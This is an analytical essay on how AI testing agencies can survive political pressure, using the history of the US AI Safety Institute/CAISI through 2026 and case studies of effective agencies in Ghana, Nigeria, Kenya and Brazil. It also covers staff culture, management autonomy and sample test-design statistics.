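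Other public bodies could also become allies if they rely on the agency's work. A central bank might need it to examine lending software, and an electoral commission might send it suspicious recordings. Both would lose that help if the government closed the agency. The agency is safer with several such users than with one sponsor, who may lose office or start directing it against rivals, as happened with tax audits in Zambia. But these bodies would probably support the agency less strongly than a president would, and they may keep quiet in a serious dispute.

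The desire for foreign approval is a less reliable motive for protecting an agency, judging by the executive agencies that donors promoted. According to Fjeldstad and Moore, governments also set up revenue authorities partly to show donors and lenders that they were serious about reform. They could show this just by opening the office, whether or not it later did its job.

An agency is hardest to protect from large investors, because even a friendly finance minister may side with them. A phone company that plans to build a data centre can complain to the president about an unfavourable test result, just as Uganda's large taxpayers did about Aslund. If the agency had published the passing score before the test and applied it to every supplier, the company would find it harder to claim that the agency had singled it out, though the president could still intervene.

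Secure funding would help the agency survive a political quarrel. The government could charge suppliers a fee on every public AI contract, whether the product passes or fails, so that the agency gains nothing by passing it. At $30,000 a person, a team of twelve costs $360,000 a year in salaries. A 1% fee would cover that only if the government bought $36 million of AI a year, and many small states probably buy much less. They would have to pay most of the cost from the ordinary budget, which is another reason for the finance minister to be the agency's sponsor. Somebody else should then test the finance ministry's own software, because the agency would depend on that ministry for money.

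## What happens to an AI institute when its political backing changes?

The American AI institute has skilled staff and access to unreleased models, but no statute establishes it, and the government can replace its director at will. It has outlived the administration that created it. Its history since 2023 is a good test of how far competence can protect an agency with little insulation from politics.

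### An institute created by order

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Biden acted through an executive order, which the next president can cancel without Congress's approval. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards.

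The institute wrote guidelines and tested new models, including one it tested jointly with Britain's institute before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help with its guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

The US institute's budget was small from the start. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page, gives the first budget as $10 million in March 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for forty people and leaves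 nothing for computing.

### Surviving a new president

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. The institute stayed open but lost its leaders. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute, announced her departure in early February.

Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people on probation, which typically covers the first year in a federal job. Meyer notes that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. These dismissals could have removed most of its staff while leaving NIST's older laboratories mostly intact, even if nobody had meant to single out AI.

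Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, disputes the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up American AI. He says NIST carries out policies that others set, so dismissing its experts would mainly make those policies harder to carry out. This is a good defence of NIST as a whole but a weaker one of its AI institute, which Frazier himself says the Biden administration created to pursue a particular approach focused on reducing risk.

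The institute survived the threat, and the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have helped. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted the world to adopt American AI standards. In June 2025 he renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few months after Britain renamed its own. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

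CAISI kept testing models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. This finding was useful to a government competing with China. Like China's salt service after 1927, CAISI had something to offer new leaders who had little sympathy for its origins.

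By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could measure the models' capabilities. The companies had therefore kept cooperating after the change of president, although CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the new government's instructions.

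### Two directors gone in three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. According to Mitchell, the Commerce Department said Burns was still joining when it decided on another direction.

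The two accounts give different motives, but in both the administration dropped a technical expert almost immediately. Keeping Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models would have dealt with an ordinary conflict of interest, but it would not have helped if the White House objected to anyone from that company.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over but resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes two named Commerce Department spokespeople on this, as well as an unnamed department official who said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only on 30 June, also became acting head of CAISI. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November.

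### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

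A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order. The order is public, but the Journal's account of the instruction to CAISI relies on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and supported a role for the agency, but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

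CAISI's later output shows that any halt was partial, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged a Chinese model to be about as capable as an American one released in December 2025. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute about another Chinese model, followed six days later. CAISI has also published an assessment of GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November it issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

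NIST lists no separate report on an American model since June. But the CAISI evaluations it lists from before June were also of Chinese models, and they are a small fraction of the 40 or more CAISI had completed. The order may have stopped forthcoming reports on American models, or it may have formalized an existing practice of not publishing such reports.

American models do appear in the newer reports as comparisons. In the Kimi K3 assessment, testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how well those safeguards would stop a real attacker. A foreign government choosing between Chinese and American products therefore learns much less about the American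 safeguards than about the weaknesses of the Chinese ones.

### Who gives CAISI its instructions?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but some of its staff may now answer to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official as saying that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

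In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

All of these sources are unnamed, and the two reports may describe the same arrangement. Still, the reports come from people in different positions, and Budd's letter offers some indirect support. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios in June and only copied Lutnick, which suggests that he already thought the White House made the decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether White House officials have changed a test result or only choose what CAISI works on.

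It has also been unclear whom in the White House a director should try to win over. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, left in March and had no successor by July. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) described several officials with influence over AI policy in June, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had clashed with Cairncross. In October, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force has 120 days to report, so CAISI's position could change again in early 2027.

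The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

### The case for moving tests to the security agencies

The government has reasons for bringing CAISI closer to the White House and the security agencies. According to Reuters, the White House official cited problems with coordination. The NSA also knows far more than a standards agency about how hostile states break into computers. A detailed report on a model's ability to attack a power grid could help an attacker if it were published. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought working near the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

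Critics told the news agency that officials might soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more generally that the administration's agency cuts, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the results of secret tests must also be secret. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part, so CAISI could use the NSA's knowledge and still publish its reports. The Kimi K3 assessment gave average scores for the strongest American models without describing a method that an attacker could copy, so needing to keep some details secret does not justify withholding whole reports.

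The NSA is also a poor choice for most of the work an importing country needs. A code-breaking agency has no special knowledge of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Hausa. In a country with few engineers, the security service may well employ several of the best, so a president could be tempted to put AI testing there. The results would probably be secret by default, and the service would have to judge the government's surveillance systems while using some of them itself.

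### Would stronger protections have held?

The institute lacked a statute, a fixed term for its director, a budget of its own and a legal duty to publish. Each would have helped against some of the pressures it faced:

| Pressure | Statute | Fixed term for the director | Own budget | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened dismissals, 2025 | Only if it protected staff | No | No | No |
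| New name and aims, 2025 | Yes, if it set them out | No | No | No |
| Removal of Burns, 2026 | Only if it limited dismissal | Perhaps, once he had formally started | No | No |
| Reported publication halt, 2026 | Only if it covered publication | Slightly, by making refusal safer | No | Yes, except for classified findings |
| Reported White House control, 2026 | Partly, if it named who gives instructions | Slightly | Slightly | It would make altered results easier to spot |

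Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. A president who wanted to close it would then have to persuade Congress or defy the law. But a statute that only guaranteed CAISI's existence would still let the commerce secretary choose its director and decide what it tests. NIST itself has had a founding law since 1901 and still faced the threat of mass dismissals in 2025.

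A fixed term would not have kept Fall, who resigned, or filled the vacancy he left. It might not have protected Burns either. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the sole head of the consumer finance regulator at will, despite a law against it. CAISI's director has a lower rank, so the courts might treat the post differently. Letting a senior scientist take over automatically when the post falls vacant would be simpler and depend less on the courts.

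None of these pressures involved a budget cut, so an independent income would have mattered less than one might expect. A larger budget might have helped indirectly, because an agency with $10 million has reason to welcome a move that promises more money.

The duty to publish is the protection that most directly addresses what happened in June. But the government can classify a finding, and a developer that voluntarily lends CAISI a model could stop if every fault became public. The law could instead require a public list of completed tests, with the model, the date, the subject and the reason for withholding any result. The list would tell an attacker very little, but it would show whether CAISI had stopped testing American models or only stopped reporting on them.

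None of this would stop a White House official from calling an engineer. A rule could require staff to record such calls and accept instructions only from the director, but an engineer who can easily be dismissed may prefer not to record them. Ordinary staff therefore need job security, as the director does. Staff are easiest to dismiss during probation, so a new agency could shorten it or do most of its hiring well over a year before an election.

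### What kept CAISI going

CAISI still had some important support by late 2026, though it came from the firms whose models it tests. Developers had renewed or widened their agreements, and xAI, which had stayed out of the original group, had signed one. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may prefer to deal with one competent office, and Lutnick had made CAISI their main government contact for testing.

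Budd and Obernolte, who defended CAISI in Congress, both belong to the president's party, so their support was not simply a way of opposing Trump. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on some systems. These efforts had not produced a permanent director or a law by November.

Some of the technical staff have left, but those who remain still produce detailed work, including the draft that came out more than two weeks after the Associated Press story. Being part of NIST has probably helped. When Fall resigned, NIST's director could step in, and its payroll, laboratories and website did not depend on who ran CAISI. A new unit of twelve people in a small ministry would have no such parent unless the government put it inside an established body, such as a central bank or a national standards agency. The parent could keep the unit running between directors,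 but a minister who controlled the parent could still change the unit's purpose.

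## How does a mission culture form, and can it be built on purpose?

An agency has a mission culture when its staff share norms that lead them to work for its purpose without close supervision. In such an agency, an engineer might repeat a doubtful test even though nobody would know if she skipped it. A statute can give an agency a budget and a director, but it can't make staff behave this way. Research on effective agencies describes in fair detail how such norms spread once a few people hold them, but it is less clear whether a government can create them deliberately.

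### How staff learn to work differently

McDonnell argues that people learn these norms mainly by watching their colleagues. A young man doing national service in the Ghanaian finance ministry's research division knew the common view that civil servants arrive late, leave early and expect a present for their help. Then he saw senior officials still at their desks at nine or ten at night, and watched his boss turn down gifts from people the boss had helped. Refusing a present can cause offence in Ghana, and officials don't learn how to refuse politely from a rule against bribery.

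Managers reinforced the norms in small ways. Most Ghanaian agencies have a sign-in sheet, but at the communications regulator an official read it and spoke to anyone who was late. He told McDonnell that lateness would become normal if he stopped.

Slacking is easy to notice in a small group. Support staff in Ghana's other high courts often carry files between buildings, which gives them an excuse to disappear. In the Commercial Courts, each judge has a small team in the same building, and if one member is away, the work falls on a particular colleague. Three of these staff told McDonnell they would feel bad about that even if the colleague never complained. The judiciary had transferred some of them by letter without their asking, so volunteers' enthusiasm can't fully explain their behaviour.

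Comparing themselves with worse offices gave staff a reason to keep going. Staff of the finance ministry's division called it "the engine of the ministry", while people in McDonnell's comparison units rarely mentioned pride in their work. Outsiders added pressure too, as lawyers who knew the Commercial Courts' reputation expected staff to type an urgent order the same day. The courts and the division had also each transferred out a colleague who fell short, a step so unusual in Ghana's civil service that newer staff knew the story.

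Nearly everyone in the finance division signed up for an interview with McDonnell, and all of them came on time or five minutes early. This let her check their claims about punctuality, which was useful because people in admired units may flatter themselves.

### Who starts it?

McDonnell attributes the start of a mission culture to a founding cadre, a first group of staff whose habits later recruits learn. Many influential people in the four units she studied had a first degree from a Ghanaian university and an advanced degree from abroad, which was much less common among other graduates in the civil service. She calls the result "dual habitus", meaning practical familiarity with two ways of working. The local degree gave them friends throughout the Ghanaian elite and a sense of what colleagues would accept. Abroad they had worked in organisations where people kept to deadlines. When McDonnell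 asked how their time abroad had influenced them, they hardly mentioned what they had studied. One answered, "efficiency, punctuality, deliver on time, meeting deadlines".

This helps explain why anyone would go first, even though one punctual person achieves little alone. Someone who has seen a whole office work punctually can expect the effort to bring results once others join in. McDonnell thinks a short stay changes little, while someone who stays away too long loses touch, and colleagues may treat their ideas as foreign.

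She acknowledges that talent or ambition could explain the pattern, because ambitious people are more likely both to study abroad and to work hard at home. Sir Richard Dane of China's salt service had the opposite background. He was a foreigner with long experience in Asia, and his case suggests that experience of two systems matters more than a foreign degree. A Ghanaian who has spent five years in a well-run bank in Accra might do just as well.

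An AI agency could look for founders who have worked at an AI company or a foreign institute and also know how their own government approves a budget. Few countries have many such people. An agency could instead pair an engineer from abroad with an experienced local official, but McDonnell's theory is about individuals who have both kinds of experience, so we can't infer from it that a pair would work.

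### Nigeria's medicines regulator

One of McDonnell's comparison cases is the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC), which checks food, medicines and bottled water in Nigeria. Michael Roll's chapter in Bierschenk and Olivier de Sardan's *States at Work* (2014) describes how it changed after 2001. The military government had set up NAFDAC in 1993 and banned it from the ports in 1996, so it could not stop counterfeit medicines arriving there. Nigerians considered it ineffective, and some West African countries had banned all medicines made in Nigeria.

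President Olusegun Obasanjo appointed Dora Akunyili, a pharmacist from outside his party and the usual political networks. Her previous employer, a public fund, had given her £17,000 for medical treatment in London, including an operation. She turned out not to need the operation and returned the remaining money. Obasanjo, who was looking for someone honest, heard the story. Akunyili also had a personal reason to want the job, because her diabetic sister had died in 1988 after an injection of fake insulin.

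She replaced some of the staff and introduced written tests and interviews for directors' posts, with independent professionals leading the panels. Departments had been feuding, so she refused to hear about a problem until at least two directorates had discussed it. Employees who reported corruption could earn a promotion or a training course abroad. She also persuaded the government to let NAFDAC hire, promote and pay its own staff, at salaries well above those in most government departments.

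The campaign against counterfeits began at the ports, where Obasanjo let inspectors return in 2001. By NAFDAC's own count, it destroyed substandard products worth more than $200 million between 2001 and 2009 and won 45 convictions related to counterfeit drugs, with 60 more cases pending. McDonnell notes that besides punishing offenders, NAFDAC ran well-received workshops for the public and for small producers of drinking water.

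Akunyili became famous, winning Transparency International's Integrity Award in 2003 and hundreds of other awards. The counterfeiters responded with violence. Attackers vandalised and set fire to several NAFDAC laboratories and offices. Others threatened inspectors, and there were several attempts to bribe Akunyili and to kill her. McDonnell suggests that outside opposition can make officials identify more strongly with their agency, though it must also frighten some away.

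Roll collected the main measurements of NAFDAC's performance from press reports and a poll:

| Measure | 2001 | Later | Where Roll got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines deficient in some way | About 80% | No matching figure | Press report, 2005 |
| Medicines that were fake | About 41% | 16.7% in 2006 | Press report on a 2006 survey |
| Medicines not registered with NAFDAC | 68% | 19% in 2006 | Press report, 2008 |
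| Nigerians who rated NAFDAC effective | No matching figure | 70% in 2007, the highest of any government agency | National opinion poll |

The share of medicines that were fake fell by about three-fifths in five years. The 80% and 16.7% figures can't be compared, because the first covers every kind of defect and the second covers only fakes. The fall in fakes is a large improvement if the two surveys sampled similar shops, but Roll doesn't explain how the shops were chosen. The fall in unregistered medicines partly reflects paperwork, since a firm can register a product without changing it.

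### How much depended on Akunyili?

Roll concludes that her leadership was crucial but could not have succeeded alone. Obasanjo wanted to repair Nigeria's reputation while he negotiated relief on its foreign debt, and deaths from fake medicines were damaging it. At about the time she arrived, NAFDAC also returned to the ports, gained control over hiring and began receiving more income. Her predecessor had worked mostly under military rule with none of these advantages, so comparing the two directors can't isolate her contribution.

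A second Nigerian agency suggests that the conditions mattered as well as the person. NAPTIP, the agency against human trafficking, began work in 2003 under Carol Ndaguba, a former director of public prosecutions. She too had the president's support, freedom to choose her staff and power to prosecute. By mid-2009 NAPTIP had rescued more than 3,500 people and won 57 convictions. But these two cases are not enough to show that an ordinary director would have succeeded in the same conditions, because both women were exceptional managers and Obasanjo was president when both agencies became effective.

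Akunyili left at the end of 2008 to become information minister, and Paul Orhii took over in early 2009. Roll finished his research too soon to judge the change. NAFDAC did not collapse. Under Orhii it introduced a service that let buyers check a medicine by texting a code from the packet, and in 2022 the World Health Organization rated it a stable, well-functioning regulator. That rating came thirteen years after the change and covers systems and procedures, so it is weak evidence that the commitment of Akunyili's staff survived her departure.

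### Does a mission culture need an elite?

Merilee Grindle's *Divergent Cultures?* (1997) made a broader comparison of 29 public organisations, both good and poor performers, in Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Ghana, Morocco, Sri Lanka and Tanzania. The better organisations had a stronger sense of mission, managers who expected a lot of their staff, and more control over hiring. These differences separated good performers from poor ones more clearly than pay scales or formal rules did. Even with poor performers included, the study can't show whether the sense of mission or the good performance came first, since people may take pride in an organisation because it already works.

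Judith Tendler's *Good Government in the Tropics* (1997) describes a mission culture among people with no foreign degrees and little formal education. In the late 1980s the poor Brazilian state of Ceará began hiring community health workers, eventually about 7,300 of them. They visited families at home under the supervision of nurses, earned the minimum wage and had no job security. The state controlled the hiring so that mayors couldn't give the jobs to supporters. Officials interviewed applicants in their own towns and told those they rejected to report any worker who neglected families or campaigned for a politician. Radio publicity and a prize from the United Nations children's fund gave these low-paid workers standing.

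Infant deaths in Ceará fell from 102 to 65 per 1,000 births within a few years, and vaccination coverage for measles and polio rose from about 25% to 90%. Tendler had no comparison group, and other things were changing in the state, so the programme may not account for the whole fall in deaths. The vaccination figures are more closely tied to the workers' daily work. Tendler also concluded that strongly intentional leadership did not explain the successes she studied, so Ceará is a useful contrast to the story of Akunyili.

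Ceará's workers dealt in person with the families they served, and the families could complain about them. An AI agency could recruit some testers with similar ties to the public, such as nurses to mark a chatbot's answers in Hausa or Bemba. The nurses wouldn't need a foreign degree, and they may care more than an engineer would about a wrong dose for a child.

### Should managers trust their staff?

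In *Mission Driven Bureaucrats* (2024), the political scientist Dan Honig argues that governments often damage officials' good motives by managing for compliance, setting targets, demanding reports and requiring permission for every step. He prefers to give officials room for judgement, help them become competent, and connect them with colleagues and with the people their work affects. He says tight control also frustrates officials who care about the purpose, so they leave, while those who only want a salary stay and comply.

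The largest test of this idea in a state with serious administrative problems comes from Nigeria. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 government projects with a survey of management in the organisations responsible for them. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper (Rasul and Rogger, 2013), organisations one standard deviation above average in autonomy, which places them roughly in the top sixth, had completion rates about 18% higher. Those one standard deviation above average in incentives and monitoring had completion rates about 14% lower.

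The researchers suggest that monitoring can backfire because officials do several jobs and concentrate on the one their managers measure. Appraisals based on a superior's opinion also encourage staff to please the superior. If an AI agency rewarded testers for the number of products they tested, they would soon choose the easiest ones to test.

*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana. Neither study assigned management styles at random, though. Governments may watch an organisation closely because it is already failing, and good managers may give more freedom to staff who have earned it.

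An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, addresses that problem. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) worked with the provincial government to study 600 procurement officers, who buy ordinary supplies for public offices, and shifted decisions from monitors to some of them. Autonomy alone cut the prices these officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The gain was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they explain that monitors are also officials with interests of their own, so how much freedom an officer should have depends on whether the officer or the monitor cares more about the organisation's goals.

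Trust fails when the staff are the bigger problem. At Uganda's revenue authority, where networks of relatives had spread through the staff, more freedom would probably have meant more bribes. Honig accepts that control works better when managers can easily check the output and the staff don't share the agency's purpose. An agency therefore has to hire well before it can supervise lightly, and a government that can't stop ministers from filling the posts should not adopt light supervision alone.

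Even committed testers need some fixed rules, because a company can dismiss both results if two testers score the same chatbot differently. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, the journal version of the Ghanaian research, finds that monitoring did less harm when the task was clear in advance. An AI agency could write down exactly how to score an answer and check that everyone follows those rules. It could still let testers decide where to look for faults, since the dangerous ones are often those that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

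### Making an invisible success visible

AI oversight succeeds mostly by preventing harm, which gives staff little to celebrate. NAFDAC had a similar problem because nobody knows which patients it saved, but it could point to warehouses of fake drugs and a falling share of fakes in the shops. NAPTIP staff met people they had rescued. One officer told Roll's team that passion for the victims made investigators "go any mile", and some reportedly used their own cars when no official car was available.

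Roll found that having the power to prosecute cases themselves also motivated staff at both agencies, because they didn't have to hand their evidence to a slow or corrupt police force and watch the case disappear. A testing institute without legal powers can't offer that, but before a test begins it could get a ministry to promise in writing to answer each finding within a month.

The first task matters because a new agency has little time to win support. *Why do some bits of the State function* (Green, 2020), a review of Roll's edited book on effective agencies, reports that strong heads of state usually created such agencies within two years of taking power, and that quick, politically tangible results helped defuse opposition. For many countries, the best first task looks like testing the health advice that popular chatbots give in local languages. People readily understand the danger,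 the test takes weeks, and no minister has to admit a mistake. A welfare system that wrongly accuses pensioners may do more harm, but the minister responsible will resist an investigation. Exposing fake election recordings would attract more attention, but many people might decide that the agency works for the other side.

Suppose the agency asks a chatbot 300 health questions and doctors judge 60 of the answers dangerous, or 20%. It publishes the result and sends the details to the developer. Six months later it asks 300 new questions, so that the developer can't pass by correcting only the old answers, and the doctors find 24 dangerous ones, or 8%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

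√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 300 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 12-point improvement is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. With 50 questions in each round, the standard error would be 6.8 points, and the same improvement could plausibly be chance. The agency still couldn't take credit for the whole improvement, because developers keep updating their models. But it would have a number that staff and journalists can follow from year to year, much as Nigerians could follow the share of fake medicines.

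Even if the developer ignores a small country's findings, clinics could tell patients which chatbot gave the worst advice, and testers could visit those clinics to hear how people use the chatbot. A few visits would improve testers' morale more than a mission statement would.

### When the mission distorts the judgement

People who join an agency to protect patients may start to treat every company as an opponent. Staff who are proud of being better than other offices can come to look down on outsiders, and a tester who expects to find danger can keep changing the questions until the product fails. NAFDAC had more reason than most agencies to see enemies, since criminals were burning its offices. Most firms that sell AI systems are not like drug counterfeiters, and an agency that treats them that way will lose their cooperation.

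A strong mission can also make staff too lenient. If the government tells them their purpose is to help the country adopt AI, they may see a failed test as an obstacle to their own success. The risk grows when the company being tested is a national favourite or lends the agency models that it could withdraw. NAFDAC's work helped revive Nigeria's pharmaceutical industry, but regulators who are proud of an industry's growth may hesitate to close one of its factories.

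Registration fees give a regulator a reason to keep firms in business, and penalties give it a reason to find fault if it keeps the money. From 2003, NAFDAC raised more than two-thirds of its income from registrations, sanctions and penalties. An AI agency can avoid the incentive to find fault by sending fines to the treasury.

Staff rarely notice their own bias, so the agency has to measure it. It could remove product names from the chatbots' answers before doctors mark them, and mix in 100 answers that an outside panel has already judged, half of them safe and half dangerous. Doctors who fail ten of the 50 safe answers are too harsh, and those who pass ten of the 50 dangerous ones are too lenient. This wouldn't catch bias in the choice of products, because a team that dislikes one company can test its products more often. The agency could also publish its rule for choosing products, such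 as testing the five most widely used chatbots every year, and explain any exception.

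## How long do effective agencies last, and what ends them?

Researchers disagree on how long an agency must perform well to count as a pocket of effectiveness. Roll requires about five years, while Leonard requires ten. In Hickey's 2023 study, many of the periods of good performance barely reached five years, so Leonard's rule would exclude much of the best evidence on African agencies.

An agency's age is a poor guide to how long it has been effective. The Bank of Ghana has operated since 1957, but inflation in Ghana was 123% in 1983. Judging how long an agency was effective requires knowing how long its good results lasted and whether its skilled staff and their habits outlasted those results.

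### Ghana's two good spells

*Political settlement dynamics and the emergence and decline of bureaucratic pockets* (Abdulai, 2021) follows Ghana's finance ministry, central bank and tax agencies from about 1970 to 2018, using official figures and 64 interviews. All three did badly in the 1970s, when coups brought in a series of short-lived governments that each reversed the last one's policies. Between independence in 1957 and 1982, finance ministers lasted less than three years on average, and some central bank governors lasted less than one.

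Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings took power for the second time at the end of 1981. He relied on a few economists, most of whom had no political following, and kept them in their posts. Kwesi Botchwey was finance minister for at least ten years, and G. K. Agama ran the central bank for about nine. The tax agencies dismissed 28 officials, retired another 230, raised salaries to match those at banks, and kept a small share of what they collected to pay for training and supervision. All three institutions improved from about 1984.

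Rawlings allowed competitive elections in 1992, and performance soon became erratic. The government ended the tax agencies' revenue share at the start of 1993. Botchwey tried to control the budget of the national oil company, whose chief executive was a close ally of Rawlings. Botchwey resigned in August 1995, mainly because he could not restrain public spending, including a plan to spend heavily before the 1996 election. A purge then removed much of the ministry's technical team.

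The second good spell began when John Kufuor became president in 2001. His finance minister, Yaw Osafo-Maafo, held the budget deficit to 3.2% of national income in 2004, although it was an election year. Tax collection improved faster than at any other time in Abdulai's record. Kufuor won the election and promptly moved Osafo-Maafo to another job. By the next election year, 2008, the deficit was 14.9%. The world financial crisis can explain only part of the increase, because deficits had also jumped in the election years 1992, 1996 and 2000.

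| Institution | First good spell | What went wrong | Second good spell | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 1984–1991 | Election spending, then the minister's resignation and a purge | 2001–2004 | The president moved the minister |
| Tax agencies | 1984–1991 | Tax exemptions for allies, rivalry between offices, loss of the revenue share | 2001–2004 | The head of the main tax service retired and the minister left |
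| Central bank | Mid-1980s to 1994 | Lending to the government around elections | Early 2000s to about 2007 | Heavy lending in 2008, then weak bank supervision |

The first spells pass Roll's test, but only the central bank's first spell comes close to Leonard's ten years. Two of the second spells fail even Roll's test.

Governments also began replacing senior officials whenever the ruling party changed. A central bank governor's term should run independently of elections, but incoming governments press governors and their deputies to resign. They replace the tax authority's top managers almost automatically. Abdulai found that governments leave the authority's commissioners general in "acting" positions to make them easier to control.

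Yet both of the finance ministry's good spells ended without a change of government. Rawlings was still president when Botchwey resigned, and Kufuor had just won a second term when he moved Osafo-Maafo out of the ministry. In Uganda, too, the revenue authority first declined under the president who had protected it. An agency that prepares only for its sponsor's defeat may be unprepared if the sponsor withdraws support while still in office.

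### Kenya's slower decline

Mwai Kibaki, an economist and former finance minister, became president of Kenya at the end of 2002. Economic growth rose from about 0.5% that year to about 7% in 2007, but by then his coalition was already breaking up. He lost a referendum on a new constitution in 2005, and after the violence that followed the disputed 2007 election, he had to share power with his rival, Raila Odinga.

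The economic agencies held up better than the coalition, perhaps because the same people stayed in charge. Michael Waweru ran the revenue authority from 2003 to 2012, and Joseph Kinyua was the finance ministry's top civil servant from 2004 to 2013. In her afterword to Hickey's 2023 book, Strauss concludes that Kenyan agencies with stable, well-connected leaders kept performing well as power gradually dispersed. Eventually politics became so divided that all of them weakened substantially.

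Kibaki's successor, Uhuru Kenyatta, fell out with his deputy, William Ruto, after 2018, so the main contest for power was within the government. Public debt rose from just over 40% of national income in 2013 to about two-thirds in 2022, though railway loans and the pandemic account for part of the increase. Long-serving leaders seem to have given Kenya's agencies several extra years of effectiveness, more than Ghana's agencies got after 2004.

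### From divided politics to weaker agencies

Abdulai's study tests Hickey's 2019 argument. When power disperses, a ruler has rivals strong enough to remove him, either at the next election or from inside his own party. He then favors jobs and contracts he can hand out now over reforms that take eight years to pay off. A director who refuses to release money for those jobs and contracts becomes a liability and leaves early. The next director gets the post for loyalty, and staff who see that loyalty brings promotion have less reason to copy their most conscientious colleagues.

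Short terms could be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since governments also dismiss people who do badly. Abdulai argues that new governments in Ghana usually replaced officials because they wanted jobs for supporters and officials they could trust, rather than for poor performance. According to DeMattee, Mai Hassan's *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020) reconstructed some 15,000 postings of about 2,000 Kenyan administrators over fifty years. It found that leaders moved officials often to keep them from forming local ties that competed with their loyalty to the leader. These were territorial administrators, however, not economists or tax specialists.

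An agency can move its staff often without harm. China's salt service also did this, but its officials stayed in the service and took their experience to their new posts. The damage comes when experienced people leave the agency or when their replacements join for the wrong reasons.

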